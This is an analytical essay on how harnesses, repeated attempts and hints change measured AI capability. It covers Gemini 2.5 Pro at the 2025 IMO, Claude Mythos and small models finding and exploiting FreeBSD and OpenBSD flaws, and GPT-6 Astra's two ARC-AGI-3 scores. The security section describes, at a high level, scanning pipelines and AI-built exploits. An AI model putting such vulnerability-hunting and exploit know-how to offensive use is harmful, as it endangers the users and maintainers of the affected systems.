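The 2025 problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that a coach of the American team rated five of them easy or medium and the sixth extremely hard. Davis and Marcus's *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025) reports that only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on Problem 6, while 45 finished on exactly 35 points. Most gold medallists therefore earned their medals with five perfect proofs.

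### Thirty-two attempts and a tournament

The lower score comes from MathArena, a project that tests models on maths contests as soon as the organisers release the problems, before they can get into training data. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, had each model write 32 proofs for every problem. The model then compared its own proofs in pairs, in a knockout tournament, to choose one. Two human judges marked the winning proof independently, without knowing which model had written it. The team repeated this four times and averaged the scores.

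Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3 points. It got 5.0 out of 7 on Problem 3, 4.0 on Problem 5, 3.3 on Problem 4, 1.0 on Problem 1, and 0 on Problems 2 and 6. No other model that was public at the time scored as high. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the contest, scored 16.0, which was also too low for a bronze medal.

Sources disagree about whether Gemini solved any problem completely. Epoch AI reports that it solved Problem 3 in at least one of the four runs. The mathematician Emily Riehl says in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* that none of the public models produced a fully correct solution. An average of 5.0 is compatible with either account.

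MathArena's test differed greatly from default prompting. One of its judges looked at some of the proofs from before the tournaments and estimated that the models would have scored under 10%, or about four points, without selection.

Picking the best of many attempts helps only if one of them is good and the judge can find it. Suppose a model proves a theorem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. But if only one is correct, it has to win five rounds in a row to win the tournament. If the model prefers a correct proof to a faulty one 80% of the time, that happens only 33% of the time. Voting, which worked for single moves in the Tower of Hanoi, is not much use here, because correct proofs of the same theorem are rarely identical.

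### Checking and revising

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, got the higher score with a pipeline, a fixed sequence of prompts in which the model checks and revises its own work. (This is not the Huang of the self-correction experiments.) It has six steps:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt demands rigour and tells the model to present partial results, rather than guess, if it can't find a complete proof.
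2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, the same model acts as a verifier. It goes through the proof step by step and lists the faults without fixing them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification.
4. As an option, the model reviews this list and deletes any faults that are not real.
5. The model revises the solution in response to the list, and the process goes back to step 3.
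6. The pipeline accepts a solution if it passes the verifier five times, and rejects it if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution, and give no more exact figure than that.

Some of the improvement probably came from extra thinking time. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per response, and it almost always used them all in step 1. Huang and Yang say that this is not enough for a typical IMO problem. Each later step let the model use up to 32,768 more.

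The five checks are meant to catch errors that a single check misses. If the verifier missed an error 20% of the time, and the five checks were independent, the error would get through all five about once in 3,000 times. But the same model does all five checks, and a model that cannot identify why a step fails may miss the error every time. Huang and Yang say that their verifier seldom misses critical errors, but they base this on experience and give no error rate.

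The pipeline solved Problems 1 to 5 but failed on Problem 6, where the model tried to prove that the answer was 4,048. The correct answer is much smaller. Five perfect solutions are worth 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The latest version of the paper reports an accuracy of about 85.7%, which would be 36 points, but 35 out of 42 is 83.3%. The main evidence for the result is the proofs, which Huang and Yang published in full. Epoch AI noted in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified the result. Verification matters because losing a single point would have meant silver instead of gold.

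### The hints

In the first two versions of the paper, Huang and Yang told the model to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. The three problems it solved without hints are worth 21 points, enough for a bronze medal but not a silver.

Huang and Yang called these hints general, but the first was in effect quite specific, because it pointed straight to an induction argument that works for Problem 1. That problem is about n lines that together pass through every point of a triangular grid. The task is to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. As Epoch AI explains, the key is that if n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves the same problem with one line fewer, so every larger case reduces to n = 3.

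The third version of the paper, dated 31 July, added solutions to both problems, which the pipeline had found without hints after more sampling. A fourth version reported that the pipeline also solved the same five problems with GPT-5 and with xAI's Grok 4. Huang and Yang concluded that the hints had only saved computing time. If the new proofs are correct, their conclusion seems right for these two problems.

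MathArena's scores fit this history. Gemini had already earned about half the marks or more on Problems 3, 4 and 5, which needed no hints, but almost none on Problems 1 and 2. Checking and revising can fix a proof that is almost complete.

### What changed between the two tests

| Condition | MathArena | Huang and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Tools and web search | None | None |
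| Attempts at each problem | 32, repeated four times | Number not given |
| What happened to the attempts | A tournament chose one | The model checked and revised them |
| Hints | None | On two problems at first, later none |
| Marking | Two independent judges | No independent marking |
| Result | 13.3 points, the average of four runs | 35 points, from the solutions that succeeded |

The last row matters because a proof that turned up in one run out of twenty would hardly affect an average, but would be enough to claim that the model is "capable of" finding it. The two teams therefore differed in the reliability they required as well as in the set-ups they permitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably win bronze with 32 attempts and a tournament, but it could reach gold with checking, revision and an unstated number of runs, provided that the proofs would have satisfied the official markers.

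The comparison doesn't show how much the checking itself contributed, and the 2023 experiments on unaided self-correction give some reason to doubt that it was much. A test of whether revision beats selection here would have to give both methods the same amount of computing.

There is better evidence that the pipeline works in general. MathArena ran the published code on a 2025 contest for university students, held after Huang and Yang released the code. By Huang and Yang's account, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself, which would have placed it 92nd among the 434 human participants, and 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have placed it 3rd. This was a different exam from the Olympiad, but people other than the pipeline's designers ran the test.

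### The gold medals that OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 points a few days after the exam. Both solved the same five problems, but with unreleased systems, so their results are weak evidence of what the public Gemini 2.5 Pro could do.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects what the companies disclosed. OpenAI said that its experimental model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Three former IMO medallists chosen by OpenAI marked each proof and had to agree on the score. An OpenAI researcher said that the model "knew" it had no correct solution to Problem 6, so it did not produce one. OpenAI did not say how much computing power the model used or how many attempts it made in parallel.

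DeepMind announced its result on 21 July in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several possible solutions at once and combined them, within the time limit. DeepMind had given it further training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and general tips on approaching IMO problems. DeepMind did not disclose how much computing the system used.

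DeepMind said that IMO coordinators had officially graded its answers. The IMO's president confirmed the score of 35 but, as Riehl reports, said the organisation could not validate the methods, including the computing used and whether any humans were involved. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the exam's graders objected to the phrase "officially graded", because consulting a few coordinators is not the official process. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, another coordinator describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark answers on the spot. Neither grader claims to have found an error in the proofs.

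### Tao's altered Olympiad

The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, responded to such announcements in a series of posts in July 2025. He argued that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance the tool gets and on how people report the results. He said it is therefore tempting but wrong to view capability as "a singular quantity", so that a task is either within the ability of current tools or not.

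He illustrated this by imagining changes to the rules of the Olympiad, in which each national team has an adult leader who normally takes no part in the exam. Tao did not match his changes to particular systems, but most of them have a close counterpart:

| Tao's change | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Students get several days for each problem, or a machine that speeds up time for them | The extra rounds of reasoning in Huang and Yang's pipeline |
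| The leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient form | DeepMind's 2024 system, for which people had to prepare the problems by hand |
| Students may use calculators, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | The collection of solutions that DeepMind supplied in 2025 |
| All six students work on one problem together | Deep Think's combination of parallel attempts |
| The leader suggests promising approaches | The hints for Problems 1 and 2 |
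| The leader submits only the best of the six solutions | MathArena's tournament |
| The team silently withdraws if it has no satisfactory solution | A company that tests in private and publishes only its successes |

The students write the solutions themselves in every version, but Tao thought that students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of the other rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two results differ by about as much.

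Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and human contestants, unless somebody other than the competitors controls the testing method. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed in advance. Davis and Marcus took this as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI's achievement, but Tao added a note saying his comments were not about any single result.

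His argument resembles contextualism about "can", though he does not discuss the word's meaning. He says that the capability itself varies with the resources, whereas Lewis would say that the claim varies with the facts held fixed. The difference matters little in practice, since on both views the speaker has to state the conditions.

### Whether the extra attempts are part of the tool

Mowshowitz accepts Tao's objections but thinks they matter mainly for comparing models of similar ability. He argues that if OpenAI ran many copies of its model at once, that is something AI systems can do in the real world, and it is as fair as a human using many neurons at once. He adds that almost all high school students would still score zero with nearly all of Tao's concessions. Riehl, by contrast, compares generating many solutions and submitting the best to letting several students work separately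 and hand in a single answer, so she thinks a direct comparison with the contestants isn't entirely fair.

Both can be right, because Riehl is asking whether the contest was fair and Mowshowitz is asking what the technology can do. Someone who wants a theorem proved has no reason to limit the program to one attempt. For them, a program that generates, checks and revises proofs automatically is a better tool, although it costs more to run.

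But Mowshowitz's reply doesn't cover all of Tao's changes. Someone who gives a hint already has some idea of how to solve the problem, and a person must also discard failed runs if the program can't identify them. A user with an unsolved problem would therefore want to know how often the pipeline accepts a wrong proof. Huang and Yang's five successes don't show this. The later test on the university contest is more useful because it covered a whole exam.

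By 2026 some developers had built the extra machinery into the product. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes ChatGPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined in one opaque framework. The product got four to five problems right on a test written by research mathematicians. Customers can't remove the framework, so a claim about what the product can prove presupposes the extra resources, unlike a claim about one of the models inside it.

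## Whether small models can find the security bugs that Claude Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that people had overlooked for decades, and gave this as its reason for not releasing the model to the public. Within two days the security company AISLE reported that eight small or cheap models had all detected one of the flaws described in the announcement. But AISLE had shown its models the few dozen lines of code that contained the flaw, while Anthropic had given Mythos whole programs. In later tests, the small models got less help and most of them still detected the flaw, though they also raised many false alarms.

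### What Anthropic reported

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working attack that uses one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Its best-known examples come from two free operating systems. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD let an outsider crash a machine over the network, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD let an outsider take control of one. Mythos also wrote an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw.

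The researchers, who work for Anthropic, used a fairly simple harness:

1. They put the program and its source code in a container with no connection to the internet.
2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Starting with the highest-rated files, they assigned a separate copy of the model to each one, with a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. It could run the program to test its guesses.
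4. Another copy of the model checked each report and filtered out the minor ones.

Being able to run the program helped the model a great deal, because it could then check its findings. Most of the flaws described involve misuse of memory, which a standard tool can detect while a program runs.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, costing under $20,000 in total, found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

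They say that Mythos found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw "fully autonomously", meaning that no human took part after the initial request. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), reports emails in which Nicholas Carlini explained that he had built one harness for finding flaws and another for exploiting them, and had pointed each at FreeBSD. So the model worked alone, but inside software that a person had designed and on a target that a person had chosen. Carlini also said that Anthropic meant to showcase the exploit rather than the detection.

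Mythos found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did write attacks that required an existing account on the machine. People outside Anthropic could check very little of this in April, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and Anthropic was keeping the details secret.

Carlini and colleagues looked for unknown flaws partly because a model cannot have memorised them. A flyingpenguin post objects that the developers of a related program fixed the same faulty code in 2007, and that Mythos therefore merely retrieved the answer from its training data. The post gives no direct evidence that Mythos did this, and the old fix could have helped other models just as much.

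### Eight models and one function

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in showing that this work doesn't require Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight models only the faulty FreeBSD function, without the rest of its file, in a single prompt and without tools. The prompt explained what the function was for and which value came from the network. All eight identified the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

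The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Of the eight models, only GPT-OSS-120b fully explained it, and one other explained part of it. Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but described the OpenBSD code as robust.

People who say that a model can "find the bug" may mean any of four tasks:

1. recognising a flaw in a function that somebody hands to the model
2. recognising that a corrected version of the function is safe
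3. locating the flaw in a whole codebase
4. building a working attack.

AISLE's first test covered only the first task, while Anthropic had reported on the third and fourth. Fort also asked the models how someone might exploit the flaw, and most gave sensible answers, but none built anything. He nevertheless writes in his summary that eight out of eight models detected the FreeBSD "exploit", although they had detected the vulnerability.

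A capability claim depends partly on what information the model was given, and here that information made a great difference. The relevant passage is about 58 lines in a kernel (the core of the operating system) of about 7.5 million. Whoever selected it had already ruled out all but about one part in 130,000 of the code. The hint to use induction on the Olympiad problem narrowed the search in a similar way.

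Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He also argued that a well-designed system would isolate pieces of code by itself, as Anthropic's does when it assigns one file to each copy of the model. A program can indeed give a model every function in turn, without anyone knowing where the flaw is, and a model that recognises the flaw will then have located it. But this works only if the model seldom flags functions that have no flaw.

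### What false alarms do to a scanner

After Fort's post appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested both versions of the function and added the results to his post on 9 April. The main table covers six models, each run three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but called the corrected version vulnerable in 12 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 made this mistake every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b never made it.

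Detection alone could not distinguish the models from a program that called every function vulnerable, which would also have detected the flaw in 18 runs out of 18. The models did better than such a program in the first test, where they explained the flaw and most of them correctly calculated how much space the function had left for incoming data.

Suppose a codebase contains 10 flawed functions and 10,000 sound ones, and the scanner flags every flawed one. The number of false alarms is then 10,000 times the fraction of sound functions the scanner flags.

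| Share of sound functions flagged | False alarms | Real flaws flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (12 of 18) | 6,667 | 10 | 0.15% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

At the first rate, someone who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 28 working weeks to check them all. Even a scanner that correctly clears 99% of sound functions produces ten false alarms for each real flaw, because sound functions are so much more common than flawed ones. Repeated runs wouldn't correct the three models that made the same mistake every time.

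The 67% false-alarm rate is probably too high for ordinary code, because the corrected function looks very similar to the faulty one and Fort suspects that his prompt encouraged the models to look for trouble. Another of his tests uses a short piece of safe code that resembles a well-known kind of flaw. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 got it right, but GPT-OSS-120b got it wrong. A model's false-alarm rate evidently depends on the code, so testers have to measure it over many functions. Three correct answers about a single function are weak evidence of a low rate, since a model that was wrong half the time would still get all three right one time in eight.

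Fort accepted that a model that raised so many false alarms would overwhelm the software's maintainers. He took this as support for his main claim, that the decisive advantage lies in the system around the model, since that system has to catch the false alarms.

### Whole files and smaller pieces

*Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, followed up on the objection that AISLE had isolated the code. Semgrep gave five publicly available models either the whole file containing a flaw or only the relevant function, simply asked them to find the vulnerability, and ran each test eight times. Vidoc Security, which sells a product for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested two of the same models in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. There, the model first divided the file into pieces (42 for FreeBSD), and a separate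 copy then examined each piece. The copies could also look at other files.

The Semgrep columns count runs in which the model named the right flaw as its main finding and at least partly explained it. Vidoc counted a run only if the model found the same underlying flaw as Mythos.

| Flaw and model | Whole file (Semgrep) | Function only (Semgrep) | File divided by the model (Vidoc) |
|---|---|---|---|
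| FreeBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

Searching the same file, Opus 4.6 went from never giving the FreeBSD flaw as its main finding to finding it every time, largely because a procedure divided the work into pieces. Nobody had to tell the model which piece mattered. But both companies had chosen a file they knew contained a flaw, and Vidoc Security does not report how many false alarms the other 41 pieces produced.

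Semgrep concluded that none of the models it tested could find the two flaws without extremely revealing hints. That conclusion depends heavily on how Semgrep graded the answers. No model got full marks for the FreeBSD flaw, even when given only the faulty function, but full marks required a detail that depends on a limit set outside that function. By the looser standard in the table, two of the models found the flaw every time.

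Semgrep also said that the whole-file test followed Anthropic's method. But Anthropic paid for about a thousand runs on OpenBSD and has not said how many examined the file with the flaw. Mythos might also have missed the flaw if it had made only eight attempts.

### Scanning without hand-picked code

In AISLE's second post, *System Over Model*, Fort describes a scanner that sends every file to a small model separately. The model writes a short briefing about the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times, using a text search to check the rest of the code. It cannot run the program.

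Fort first tried the scanner with six models on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and passed the corrected version in 17 of 18. Three of the models had also taken part in the earlier test of both versions, and with the scanner they raised fewer false alarms but missed the flaw more often. Given the function alone and no review, they detected the flaw in all nine runs and wrongly flagged the corrected version in four. Given the whole file and the review, they detected it in six of nine and wrongly flagged the corrected version once. The count of false alarms seems to include only those about the original flaw, not any others about the same file.

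He then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, at most about three per hundred files. Fort and his colleagues examined the scanner's 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings, with help from coding assistants, and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. The security team was still investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. The computing for all the scanning and testing in the post cost under $100.

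This is much better evidence than the first test, because nobody told the model where to look. It shows that a cheap model in a simple scanner can find unknown bugs in a large codebase, provided that people or stronger models sort through the results. Fort argues that the full scan would have led people to the flaw that Mythos found, since the scanner treats each file independently. The test doesn't show this, because the finding would also have had to rank among the few dozen that people examined.

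*System Over Model, Tested*, by the security researcher behind clearbluejar, repeated the experiment with two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researcher teaches a paid course on this kind of work but doesn't sell a scanner. The test ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 files, including the one with the FreeBSD flaw, and the scanner didn't report the flaw on the first run with either model. Google's Gemma 4 31B incorrectly reported that the code contained a safety check. GPT-OSS-20b detected the flaw, but its review of the finding was inconclusive, and the scanner dropped it.

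When clearbluejar reran the step that each model had failed, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20b kept the finding in 11 of 14. Anyone who stopped after the first run would have concluded that these models couldn't find the flaw.

The false alarms were harder to eliminate. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings that the scanner marked as valid. When clearbluejar checked all 30 against the source code, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the flaw in question. At that rate, a scan of 35,000 files would produce about 20,000 false alarms, though these 50 files handle data from the network and may look more suspicious than most.

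clearbluejar then added a step in which the same model checked whether an attacker could actually reach each supposed flaw. This cut the 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar gave this step the FreeBSD flaw, it kept it in all five trials.

### Later evidence about Mythos

Mythos seems to raise far fewer false alarms, judging by Anthropic's own figures. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's progress report from May, says that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated as high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real, and 62.4% to be both real and at least high in severity. The comparison with Gemma's one in 30 is only rough, because the two models scanned different code with different harnesses.

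Anthropic also defines true positives generously. Its true positive rate includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers decide not to fix, according to the notes to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check.

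*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviews Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Garrity, writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 202 findings that maintainers had fixed and 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. This made him doubt the true positive rate, which was 91.4% by September. The count of 247 is weaker evidence of false positives than it seems, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and files them again. Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more informative. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

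Results on particular programs are mixed. According to Garrity, Mythos reported five findings in curl, a widely used data transfer tool, and curl's lead developer confirmed one as a vulnerability. Fort later commented that AISLE found six more vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos had finished. This shows that Mythos missed some flaws, but not that AISLE's system is better, because a fair comparison would also let Mythos search code that AISLE had already searched. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers a single kind of flaw, and Mythos came 15th out of 17 in the share of known flaws found. However, Semgrep marked Mythos's answers by a different method from the one it used for the others, and Mythos was running in a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw.

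The evidence that Mythos is better at building exploits is stronger. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos and Opus 4.6 the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. flyingpenguin counters that the test left out some of the browser's defences and that Mythos's success rate falls to 4.4% without the two flaws that yielded the most exploits. flyingpenguin also reports that an outside firm used Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw in about four hours, three days after FreeBSD published it. Anthropic says Opus needed human guidance to do so.

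Semgrep's *Mythos* points out that a working exploit proves a flaw is real, so a model that can write exploits can also discard many of its own false alarms. A flaw may still be real even if nobody manages to exploit it.

### Which claims hold up

The table sets out what each side has tested. It covers the FreeBSD flaw except in the fourth row.

| Task | Mythos | Small or cheap models |
|---|---|---|
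| Recognise the flaw in the function | No published result found | 8 of 8 models |
| Recognise the corrected function as safe | No published result found | 6 of 18 runs with one prompt |
| Locate the flaw | Found it while scanning hundreds of files | 13 of 18 runs on the one file |
| Locate unknown flaws in large codebases | Thousands reported, most still secret | Several bugs, after people reviewed the top findings |
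| Build a working attack | Yes | Not attempted |

Anthropic's main claim and AISLE's first result are compatible. Mythos could find the flaw in a large codebase and exploit it, and small models could recognise the flaw when shown where it was. By May, Anthropic said that many generally available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated vulnerabilities, and could not exploit them as effectively as Mythos. Anthropic sells a security product based on one of those models. Fort claims in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* to match Mythos at discovering unknown flaws but not at writing exploits, so the two companies no longer disagree much about exploits.

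Others claimed more than the tests supported. Vidoc Security wrote that public models could already achieve much the same results as Mythos, although it had attempted no exploit and the models it tested had reproduced two of the five cases only partly. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, was also stronger than its article, which says that neither AISLE nor Vidoc disputed Mythos's overall performance.

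The second round of tests showed that small models can detect the FreeBSD flaw without being given the function in isolation, and that the number of false alarms depends greatly on the software around the model. Whether small models match Mythos at discovery remains unsettled. Fort has also changed his claim, and now says that Mythos is not significantly better at finding unknown flaws than cheaper models that have been fine-tuned for the task and have a great harness. This allows the cheaper models much more help than the single prompt in his first test.

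The evidence only partly supports his slogan that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model." clearbluejar cut false alarms sharply by improving the system around the same model. But when Anthropic changed the model in the Firefox test and kept the task the same, it got about 90 times as many exploits. Nobody seems to have run Mythos and a small model in the same scanner on the same unfamiliar code and counted the flaws they found and the false alarms they raised.

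## Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In the security tests, the model and the software around it usually changed together. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, tested a single model, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. On a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. The harnesses differ mainly in how much of its earlier thinking the model can use when it chooses its next move.

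### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells players what the controls do or how to win, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and then make a plan. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that plays these games, reports that there are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for tests that ARC Prize runs itself, and 55 private games for a competition. Both of Astra's scores come from the semi-private games.

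The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and ignores time and computing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that presents the test, scores each completed level as (h/a)², where a is the player's number of actions and h is a human baseline, roughly the median for people who completed the level. If the baseline is 20 actions, a player who takes 20 scores 100%, one who takes 40 scores 25%, and one who takes 200 scores 1%. The maximum score for a level is 115%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games.

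A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that the model solved 62.7% of the games. A player who finished every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline on each one would score about the same. However, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once the strongest models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. This suggests that most of the points Astra lost were on levels it never finished.

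ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. Its statement that humans can solve all of the games doesn't mean that an ordinary person would score 100%. About half the people who finish a level take more actions than the median and lose credit, and those who get stuck earn nothing for the remaining levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

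### What each harness keeps

The model chooses one action at a time, and each choice is a separate request. What it can use from earlier turns depends on what the harness passes on. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a turn works like this:

1. The harness sends the current board as text, with a record of earlier moves and the notes that the model wrote.
2. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
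3. The harness carries out the action and discards the private reasoning.
4. When the record gets too long, the oldest messages drop out.

The last two steps follow OpenAI's description of the official harness in July, when the limit was 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 boards. Games can last much longer, and ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game.

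The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, a turn works like this:

1. The harness sends the new board and continues the existing conversation.
2. The model chooses an action with its reasoning from earlier turns still available.
3. The conversation keeps the new reasoning too, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read.
4. When the conversation gets too long, a summary replaces the older part. OpenAI calls this *compaction*.

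Astra can preserve a lot in its notes, using a shorthand it invented. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a moving part by its colour. But a note like this doesn't record why Astra rejected other plans. If Astra forgets and tries one of them again, the extra actions lower its score. A player who takes 50% more actions than the baseline gets only 44% of the credit.

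Some press reports exaggerated what the adapter does. Infobae's *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un ajuste clave* (2026) says the adapter let the model keep information between attempts, which sounds as if Astra could practise. ARC Prize says only that the adapter preserves reasoning between requests.

### The scores at each level of effort

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. The table gives the scores, and the costs to the nearest hundred dollars.

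| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

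The two headline scores are the best for each harness, and they come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at "low". With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% may be chance.

Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. One guess is that a model with its private reasoning turned off works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

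The adapter also needed less computing, whereas most of the methods that raised scores in the earlier disputes, such as voting and repeated checking, needed more. ARC Prize reports that the adapter runs were 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses. OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent less time reasoning before each action when it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

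### Whether the harness or the model earned the score

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it scores too close to the maximum for the test to measure much further progress. A table in the announcement lists Astra's score of 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. A footnote says Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". But Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

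*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, objects that these are not the same test and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which TNW still calls an enormous jump.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. OpenAI had already tried retained reasoning and compaction with Sol, though only on the public games:

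| Model and games | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private | 7.8% | No published result found |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two settings almost tripled Sol's score but left it far below 99.9%, so the harness alone can't account for Astra's result. The comparison is imprecise because the two sets of games differ. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, although Sol did better on them. OpenAI also doesn't say how much each setting contributed.

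The view that other models could do as well with enough help has better support. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on the leaderboard, cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims a similar result for Opus 5 with a harness that lets the model search its logs and write and run programs. Both harnesses give the model much more help than the adapter does, and the companies presumably used the public games, because ARC Prize doesn't release the others.

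ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write programs, and Astra built a maze solver and a model of the patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, since the people who took the test had no tools.

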